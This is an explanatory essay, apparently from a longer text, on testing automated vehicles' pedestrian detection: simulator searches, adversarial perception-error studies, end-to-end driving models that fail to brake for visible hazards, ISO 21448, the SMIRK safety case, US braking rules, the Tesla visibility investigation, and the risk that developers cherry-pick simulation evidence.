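A correction of this kind works only if the real tests include the condition that causes the failure. In autumn 2026, the German motoring club ADAC tested automatic emergency braking in the dark. Its press release, *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten* (2026), reports that the systems failed with reflective work clothes and children's clothes. According to ntv's *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten* (2026), some of the six current cars tested, from makers including BYD and Tesla, braked too late or not at all. Hesse's *ADAC-Studie* (2026) reports that all six detected an adult in an ordinary high-visibility vest in time to avoid a collision. Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht* (2026) reports that children in reflective clothing were detected late or not at all.

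The success with the ordinary vest suggests that reflective material alone doesn't cause the failures. The position of the reflective strips, the amount of material or the size of the person may matter. To separate the effects of clothing and size, a tester would compare the same child dummy in plain and reflective clothes. A braking failure doesn't prove that the camera's detector missed someone, because many cars combine a camera with radar, and the software that decides when to brake can also fail.

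Results were less uniform in a test by the American Automobile Association, which had a robotic adult pedestrian cross in front of four cars travelling at 25 mph, by day and at night. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, the systems had improved, but their performance with high-visibility clothing was mixed.

A simulator search can't find this weakness if every simulated pedestrian wears ordinary clothes. Reflective strips send most of a headlight's beam back towards the car, while ordinary cloth scatters it in all directions. The simulator needs to reproduce this difference, place the headlights correctly relative to the camera, and let very bright pixels saturate. If it merely paints the strips light grey, the pedestrian may become easier to detect, and the test will give false confidence that the detector can handle the clothing that caused the real failures.

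Real tests can show that a simulator lacks a parameter before anyone knows which one. Suppose a car repeatedly detects one adult dummy at 40 m on a dry night and repeatedly misses another at the same place. If both dummies have the same values for every simulator parameter, the two tests are the same scene in the simulator, so the difference must come from something the simulator leaves out. The tester can then swap the dummies' clothes, shoes and posture one at a time until the result changes, and add the property responsible to the simulator.

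## How search results are used to judge the safety of a vehicle's perception

To judge a vehicle's safety, testers have to follow detection errors through the tracker, the planner and the brakes. A miss that recurs on a real road doesn't always put anyone in danger, because a second sensor may pick up the pedestrian or the detector may find them a tenth of a second later. Correct detection doesn't always prevent a crash either. SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system described earlier, braked as soon as it could in 25 test encounters and still hit two pedestrians.

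### Small detection errors that end in a crash

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for errors that barely lower a detector's score but still make a simulated car crash. They did not render any images. Their program took the true positions of the other vehicles in CARLA, altered them and passed them to a tracker and a planner. The search had three steps:

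1. Hide one vehicle for the whole drive and check whether the car crashes. Repeat this for every vehicle.
2. For each vehicle whose absence causes a crash, find the shortest gap in detection that still causes one.
3. Put random detections back into the gap, with small errors in position and heading. Keep a change if it raises the detection score and the car still crashes.

The metric was the nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with errors in properties such as position and heading. A perfect detector scores 1.

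| Manoeuvre | Missed / found after step 2 | Score | Missed / found after step 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 48 / 330 | 0.93 | 1 / 389 | 0.98 |
| Right turn | 70 / 747 | 0.95 | 27 / 600 | 0.97 |
| Overtaking a stationary car | 63 / 278 | 0.89 | 22 / 706 | 0.96 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 69 / 613 | 0.94 | 67 / 615 | 0.94 |
| Following a car in the same lane | 172 / 293 | 0.79 | 148 / 327 | 0.81 |

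In the left turn, the car crashed although only one detection in 390 was missing. The search had also shifted the other car's reported position by 6 cm on average, mostly when the two cars were close, so the missed detection alone did not cause the crash. In some crashes, the shifts built up from frame to frame and caused tracking errors. Following a car in the same lane was much harder to disrupt, and the search had to remove 31 percent of the detections to do so.

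Most of these error patterns scored higher than 99 percent of the results from a real detector, BEVFusion, on nuScenes recordings. A high detection score therefore can't rule out a crash. It is unclear how often such errors would occur. Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues had tuned the car until it survived 100 random draws of BEVFusion's typical errors in each scenario, but 100 draws without a crash show only that the crash rate is below about 3 percent. When they altered the harmful patterns slightly at random, most of the crashes disappeared, so each pattern is probably rare, but nobody knows how many such patterns exist. The other cars also followed fixed paths, whereas a real driver might have braked.

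### Apollo with simulated cameras and lidar

Sadeghi and colleagues show that small errors can be dangerous, but they inserted those errors themselves. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, let the errors arise from simulated sensors. Their tool, SimsV, tests the driving software Apollo 7.0 with simulated cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). It starts with a single obstacle on the road and repeatedly makes a random change, such as adding a pedestrian or turning a car by 90 degrees. It keeps any new scene that activates previously inactive neurons or in which Apollo overlooks more obstacles.

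The researchers generated 1,200 scenes, ran each for five seconds, and continued the most worrying ones for up to 45 seconds. Eight runs ended in a collision, and in three others the car stopped for no reason or ended up in the wrong place. These 11 failures can't be divided by 1,200 to get a failure rate, because the search favoured difficult scenes and the researchers extended only some of them.

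With camera and lidar combined, Apollo typically detected cars in about 80 percent of frames and pedestrians in only 30 percent. Combining the sensors greatly reduced false detections compared with lidar alone, but reduced misses much less. Some of the misses may be due to the simulator, which couldn't supply Apollo with radar data and whose pedestrians may not be realistic enough for a network trained on data from real sensors.

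Individual collisions show how missed detections can lead to a crash. In one, Apollo never detected a deer crossing the street and drove into it. When a pedestrian of normal height replaced the deer, the car did not crash. In another, Apollo detected a pedestrian in only 45 percent of frames during the last four seconds. Detection became steady half a second before impact, too late for the car to stop. Intermittent detection preceded this crash, even though it is usually less dangerous than one long gap and Apollo's obstacle list already includes the tracker's output.

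### Driving models that do not react to visible objects

Some newer driving systems have no separate detector and instead use a single model that takes camera images and outputs a planned path. These include vision-language-action models, which build on networks trained on images and text, and world-action models, which build on networks that generate video. Such a model doesn't return a list of objects, so a tester can't count the ones it misses. The tester can only check whether the planned path changes in response to an object.

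In *ReactBench-AD* (November 2026), Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues did this for six models. They took recorded street scenes and inserted a stationary car, a standing pedestrian or a crossing pedestrian where the vehicle's front bumper would be 0.5 to 2 seconds later. They changed only the pixels showing the object and its shadow, so any change in the plan came from the object. An ordinary detector, D-FINE-X, found the object in 99.3 percent of the edited front-camera images.

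The models mostly kept driving with the object two seconds ahead. The table shows how much the share of safe plans rose, in percentage points, when a model could see the object, compared with its plans for the original scene. A plan counts as safe if the vehicle stays on the road and does not cause a collision.

| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
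| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

The cars had enough time to brake. A car that would reach an object in two seconds at speed v can stop before it by braking at v/4. The fastest cars in the test were travelling at 40 km/h and needed to brake at 2.8 m/s², which is much gentler than an emergency stop. The camera set-up in these scenes was unfamiliar to the two Alpamayo models. They did better on scenes like those in their training, but even in the best case 62 percent of the plans were unsafe.

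The Alpamayo models also write out their reasoning before they plan. When a pedestrian appeared, the text usually mentioned the pedestrian and said that the car should slow down or stop, but the planned path mostly did not slow down enough. Even when explicitly instructed to stop immediately, both models collided in most samples. A test of detection alone would not reveal this failure to brake for a recognised hazard. However, the experiment covered only a single four-second plan. On a road, the model would plan again many times as it approached, and might brake later.

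### Letting the planner decide where to look

If only some misses change what the car does, a system can focus on checking for those. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) first run a detector on a small copy of the camera image, 320 pixels wide. They then test how the planner would respond if an unseen object stood at each of many positions on the road. Wherever the resulting plan differs from the current one, they run the detector again at higher resolution. They also recheck the detections that led to the current plan, because one of them may be false.

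Their planner has three actions: keep going, slow down (when stopping requires at least 1 m/s²) and brake hard (at least 3.5 m/s²). If a car is keeping its speed at 30 mph, a stationary object anywhere in its lane up to the planner's limit of 80 m would change the action. If the car is already slowing down, only an object within about 26 m would, so the area to check is smaller.

In 97.5 to 98.7 percent of frames from three sets of driving recordings, the method used about a quarter of the pixels and chose the same action as a detector that processed the whole image at higher resolution. Shifting the image by one pixel changes the high-resolution detector's own action in about 1 percent of frames, so the method's agreement with it has little room to improve. But the high-resolution detector also makes mistakes, so matching its action doesn't guarantee that the action is right. The method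 found only 24 to 45 percent of the pedestrians and cyclists who required braking and whom the first pass had missed.

A tester could run the same check on the planner before rendering a scene. If a pedestrian at a certain position wouldn't change the plan, a miss there can't cause a crash at that moment. But the search would then skip any hazard the planner ignores. This planner considers only objects within 1.2 m of the middle of the car's path, so a search based on it would never place a child at the kerb.

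### What testers do with a list of failures

Suppose a search finds three groups of missed pedestrians: those more than 40 m away on unlit roads, those at any distance against a low sun, and children partly hidden by parked cars. The developer can respond in four main ways.

The quickest response is to restrict the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). With a one-second reaction time, a car that finds pedestrians only within 40 m can stop in time from about 40 mph on a dry road. On a wet road, a car can typically brake at 3.5 to 5 m/s², which reduces that speed to about 30 to 35 mph. The lower friction value that Vassilev and colleagues use would reduce it to about 26 mph. The developer can lower the car's speed limit on unlit roads to match. For half an hour each evening, the car could also avoid roads that face the sunset. The third group, scenes with parked cars, is harder to exclude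 because parked cars are so common.

Tesla currently limits the hours of its robotaxi service in Austin. According to Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, the service ran from 6 a.m. to midnight when it opened in June 2025, and Tesla later switched to an earlier closing time of 10 p.m. On October 3, 2026, Elon Musk announced an extension to 11 p.m. He said the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Within three weeks, Tesla had extended the closing time to midnight (Rockweew, *Tesla estende Cybercab até meia-noite em Austin*, 2026) and then to 1 a.m. (Rockweew, *Tesla leva robô-táxi ao autódromo de Austin para o GP de F1*, 2026).

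A closing time is a poor match for the problem Musk described. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night*, repeats an objection from the news site Electrek that the sun set in Austin just after 7 p.m. that week, so it was no darker at 11 p.m. than at 10. If the cameras can't make out a grey kitten at 10.30, they probably can't at 8.30 either. A limit based on street lighting or speed would address the weakness more directly. The later closing times don't show that detection improved, either. The last extension came with a larger service area that included the Formula 1 circuit, in time for the Grand Prix, so demand may have been a factor.

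A second response is to collect or generate training images of the failing conditions. Theodoridis and colleagues tried this with ReCogDrive, one of the models that had barely reacted. They inserted objects into about 2,000 training scenes and calculated how the car should have braked in each. They also made an equal number of images with the same objects beside the car's path, so that the model would not learn to brake at any sign of editing. After brief training on these and ordinary scenes, the average gain in safe plans rose from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points. The score for ordinary driving fell only from 86.2 to 86.0.

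The developer can also add lidar or radar, which emit their own signals and so do not depend on daylight. Waymo's current robotaxis have 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, as Potter reports, while Tesla relies on cameras. How much a second sensor helps depends on how the software combines the results. Suppose the camera misses 10 percent of pedestrians and the lidar 5 percent, and their misses are unrelated. If the car brakes when either sensor detects a pedestrian, it misses 0.5 percent. If it brakes only when both do, it misses 14.5 percent, more than with the camera alone. But the misses are often related, since a parked van, for example, hides a child from both sensors. If the camera misses everyone the lidar misses, a car that brakes on either detection misses 5 percent instead of 0.5.

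The last option is a monitor, a program that detects difficult conditions while the car is driving and makes it slow down or hand over to a person. The monitor can't detect missed pedestrians directly, because the detector has no record of them, so it has to use other signs, such as the amount of light, the contrast of the lane markings or whether the image is unlike those used in training. SMIRK's filter for unfamiliar images discarded thousands of correct detections of pedestrians. If the car slowed down after a warning instead, it would keep those detections and gain time to react.

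### Testing again after the fix

Rerunning the failing scenes after the developers retrain the detector is weak evidence that it has improved. If those scenes, or close copies of them, were in the training data, the detector may have learned only the particular streets and clothing in them. Even if they were not, some would probably pass, because a search collects many scenes in which the detector only just failed, and a different detector of the same quality would get some of them right by chance.

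The developer needs to test the retrained detector on new scenes that match the failure rule and on a random sample from the rest of the ODD. Suppose the detector originally missed 60 percent of pedestrians in far, dark scenes and 4 percent elsewhere. After retraining, it detects the pedestrians in all the scenes it failed before. It misses 25 percent in new far, dark scenes, but elsewhere it now misses 6 percent. If far, dark scenes make up 2 percent of encounters, the overall miss rate has risen from 5.1 to 6.4 percent. The developer would not discover this by testing only on the old failures and new far, dark scenes. The developer should also repeat the search, because the retrained detector may fail in conditions that the original handled well.

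Theodoridis and colleagues tested their retrained model on two kinds of scene that differed from the training images. One contained animals, which were not among the objects inserted into the training images. The gain in safe plans was 28.1 percentage points, compared with 0.1 before retraining. The other used 308 unedited recordings with a nearly stationary vehicle 5 to 15 m ahead. They changed only the speed given to the model, so that it appeared to be heading for a collision. The share of safe plans rose from 6.8 to 54.2 percent. The model had therefore learned something more general than braking for inserted objects, but it still planned unsafely in almost half of the real scenes.

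They also found that a model's score on an ordinary benchmark can rise while its reactions weaken. ReCogDrive's developers had trained it in three stages, over which its score on everyday driving rose from 84.1 to 90.8. Over the same stages, the gain in safe plans for a stationary car at speeds below 20 km/h fell from 10.4 to 3.3 percentage points. The first two stages also differ in the part of the network that outputs the path, so the training may not explain the whole drop.

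### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

An older standard for car makers, ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when a component breaks. When a detector misses a pedestrian, though, the camera, the computer and the program are usually all working as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

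The standard separates a weakness in the system from the condition that exposes it. A triggering condition is a condition in a driving scenario that sets off a hazardous behaviour although nothing is broken. For the rule "misses pedestrians beyond 60 m after dusk", the analysis might look like this:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Weakness | The detector can't pick out small, dark shapes |
| Triggering condition | A pedestrian beyond 60 m on an unlit road |
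| Hazardous behaviour | The car doesn't slow down |
| Harm | The car hits the pedestrian, if they are still in the road when it arrives |

A rule from a decision tree or a cluster of images is a candidate for the second row. It becomes a triggering condition only if the miss leads to hazardous behaviour, which the developer has to check with the tracker, planner and brakes connected. A rule that gives only a map coordinate isn't enough.

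ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers aim to shrink the group of known hazardous scenarios by changing the system or its operational design domain, and the group of unknown hazardous scenarios by searching for them. Testers can use a simulator search both to map a known problem, such as how much fog the detector tolerates, and to discover combinations of conditions that nobody had listed.

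A search can't find conditions that the simulator leaves out, such as the reflective clothing in the ADAC tests, so developers also need road driving, reports from vehicles in service, and experts to look for what is missing.

The developer chooses an acceptance criterion, justifies it and derives a target for the tests, because the standard doesn't set one acceptable level of risk for all vehicles. Suppose the criterion is less than one hazardous miss per 100,000 hours of driving. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 300,000 hours without such a miss, in conditions that match real driving. A search for failures can't supply those hours because it deliberately departs from the real mix of conditions. Its results help the developer decide what to fix before the long test begins.

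### The SMIRK safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies rarely publish theirs in full. Borg and colleagues wrote one for SMIRK in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* and released the software with it, so outsiders can follow each step. They combined ISO 21448 with AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. An AMLAS argument starts with the vehicle's safety requirements, then covers the component's own requirements, data, training and tests, and ends with its use in the complete system.

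The argument begins with a narrow operational design domain (ODD): a rural road in clear daylight, one pedestrian, and a car travelling at up to 70 km/h. When the radar reports an object that the car will reach in less than four seconds, the camera's detector must confirm that the object is a pedestrian before the car brakes. This keeps the car from braking for a traffic cone, but if the detector misses a pedestrian, the car does not brake, even when the radar has found the person.

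From this design, Borg and colleagues derived measurable requirements for the detector:

| Property | Distance | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found | Within 80 m | At least 93% |
| Pedestrians missed | Within 50 m | At most 7% |
| False detections | Within 80 m | At most 1 per 1,000 images |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | Within 80 m | At most 1% |
| Error in position | Within 80 m | At most 50 cm |
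| Processing speed | Any | At least 10 images per second |

The distances fit the car's speed. At 70 km/h, the car covers 78 m in four seconds, so a pedestrian in its path is just under 80 m away when the radar triggers a request for confirmation. With a one-second reaction time and a dry road, the car needs about 46 m to stop, slightly less than the 50 m in the second row. The camera records about 15 images between 80 and 50 m. The requirement on five-frame sequences matters because misses in different images are not independent. If they were, a 7 percent miss rate would almost never cause a problem.

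A 7 percent limit on the average miss rate could also hide a serious weakness. If 5 percent of the test pedestrians were children and the detector missed every one of them, it could still meet the requirement. To guard against this, Borg and colleagues also reported results for separate groups, including children, runners and distant pedestrians.

With the filter for unfamiliar images switched on, SMIRK missed 3.2 percent of the simulated pedestrians within 50 m, well within the limit. The result for five-frame sequences is less convincing because it passed only under the limit in the results table, which is looser than the one in the requirements. Readers can find this discrepancy only because the requirements and the results are both public.

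The conclusion that SMIRK is safe applies only to the simulated road. Training and test images came from the same simulator, so the tests can't show how the detector would respond to a real pedestrian. The ODD also excludes night, rain and crowds, the conditions in which a search would be most likely to find misses. The developers would have to repeat nearly every step to extend the safety case to darkness, starting with the distances at which the camera must confirm a pedestrian, because dipped headlights may not light a person 80 m away well enough for any camera to do so.

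### The US braking rule and UN guidance on simulation

Government tests of pedestrian detection are mostly physical. In May 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which requires new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking that responds to pedestrians in daylight and in darkness. In the track tests, the car must avoid touching a pedestrian dummy at speeds of up to about 40 mph. The tests in darkness are run with almost no ambient light, some with low beams and some with high beams. NHTSA gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply and small ones a year longer. The industry's main US trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025.

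The rule applies to the whole car, so a good result with a simulated detector doesn't count as compliance. The official tests also cover only some encounters. For example, the child dummy runs out from behind parked cars only in daylight, although the street photographs discussed earlier suggest that detectors miss children most often at night. A manufacturer can use a simulator search to look for failures in conditions between and outside those tested.

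The UN forum that writes international vehicle regulations has guidelines for automated driving that describe several kinds of evidence that should support each other: virtual tests, track tests, drives on public roads, an audit of the developer's safety work, and monitoring of vehicles in service. A developer who submits simulation results also has to show that the simulator is credible for the tests it was used for, partly by comparing its output with physical measurements. A simulator that reproduces braking accurately may therefore be acceptable for testing a planner but unsuitable for testing a camera at night.

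### The US investigation of Tesla in poor visibility

Regulators also act on real crashes. NHTSA is investigating how Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, performs in reduced visibility. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Electrek. In these crashes, sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras' view. By July 2026, the case had reached engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA either closes an investigation or seeks a recall. In October, Potter described it as still under way.

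On July 2, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, due by August 12. One was for everything connected with an internal document whose title translates roughly as "Radar saves us". Tesla stopped fitting forward radar to the Model 3 and Model Y in 2021, and NHTSA suspects the document shows the company knew about weaknesses of a camera-only system. The investigators are also examining Tesla's 2024 decision to change the warning drivers see when the system's performance is degraded from red to yellow and to remove its sound. That warning is a monitor of the kind described above, and the change gives an inattentive driver less reason to take over.

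Nine crashes don't give a failure rate, because the number of miles driven in glare, fog and dust is unknown and some crashes may have gone unreported. Each crash also involved a driver who was supposed to be watching. But the crashes do show conditions that matter on real roads. A tester could rebuild each one in a simulator and vary the sun, the dust and the speed one at a time to find when the system begins to fail. If the crash doesn't recur under the original conditions, the simulator probably lacks something important.

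### Who chooses the scenes

The best argument for accepting simulation evidence is that physical tests can't cover the same range of situations. A track test uses a few dummies at a few speeds. In a simulator, a tester can safely run thousands of dangerous encounters at dusk, repeat them after every software update and use the same ones to test every manufacturer's system. The simulator also records each miss exactly.

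The main objection is that the developer usually chooses the simulator, the ranges, the definition of a miss and when to stop. A detector can look safe because the scenes are easy, even if the developer didn't intend this. Suppose a detector fails in 5 percent of scenes, and a regulator asks for 60 random scenes without a failure. The detector has less than a 5 percent chance of passing. If the developer can try 20 different sets of 60 scenes and submit the best one, the chance of passing rises to 61 percent. The developer could then report real simulator output from that set accurately but leave out the other 19 sets.

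A regulator can prevent this by setting the ranges and the pass mark in advance and drawing the random scenes only after the developer has submitted the software. A developer who wants credit for a search should hand over the full log, including the successful scenes, the number of abandoned runs and the rule that chose each scene. An outside team could then run its own search with a different method. SimsV's tests of Apollo and the search for harmful errors by Sadeghi and colleagues both show what testers can find when they try to make the system fail.

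If the regulator chooses a fixed set of scenes and publishes it, developers will tune their systems to it, just as they can tune a car to a known track test. Keeping the scenes secret prevents this, but they are still built from the same list of parameters, so they can't reveal a problem with something the simulator leaves out. The regulator therefore also has to repeat a random selection of the simulated scenes with a real car and a dummy, and add any new conditions that road crashes reveal.
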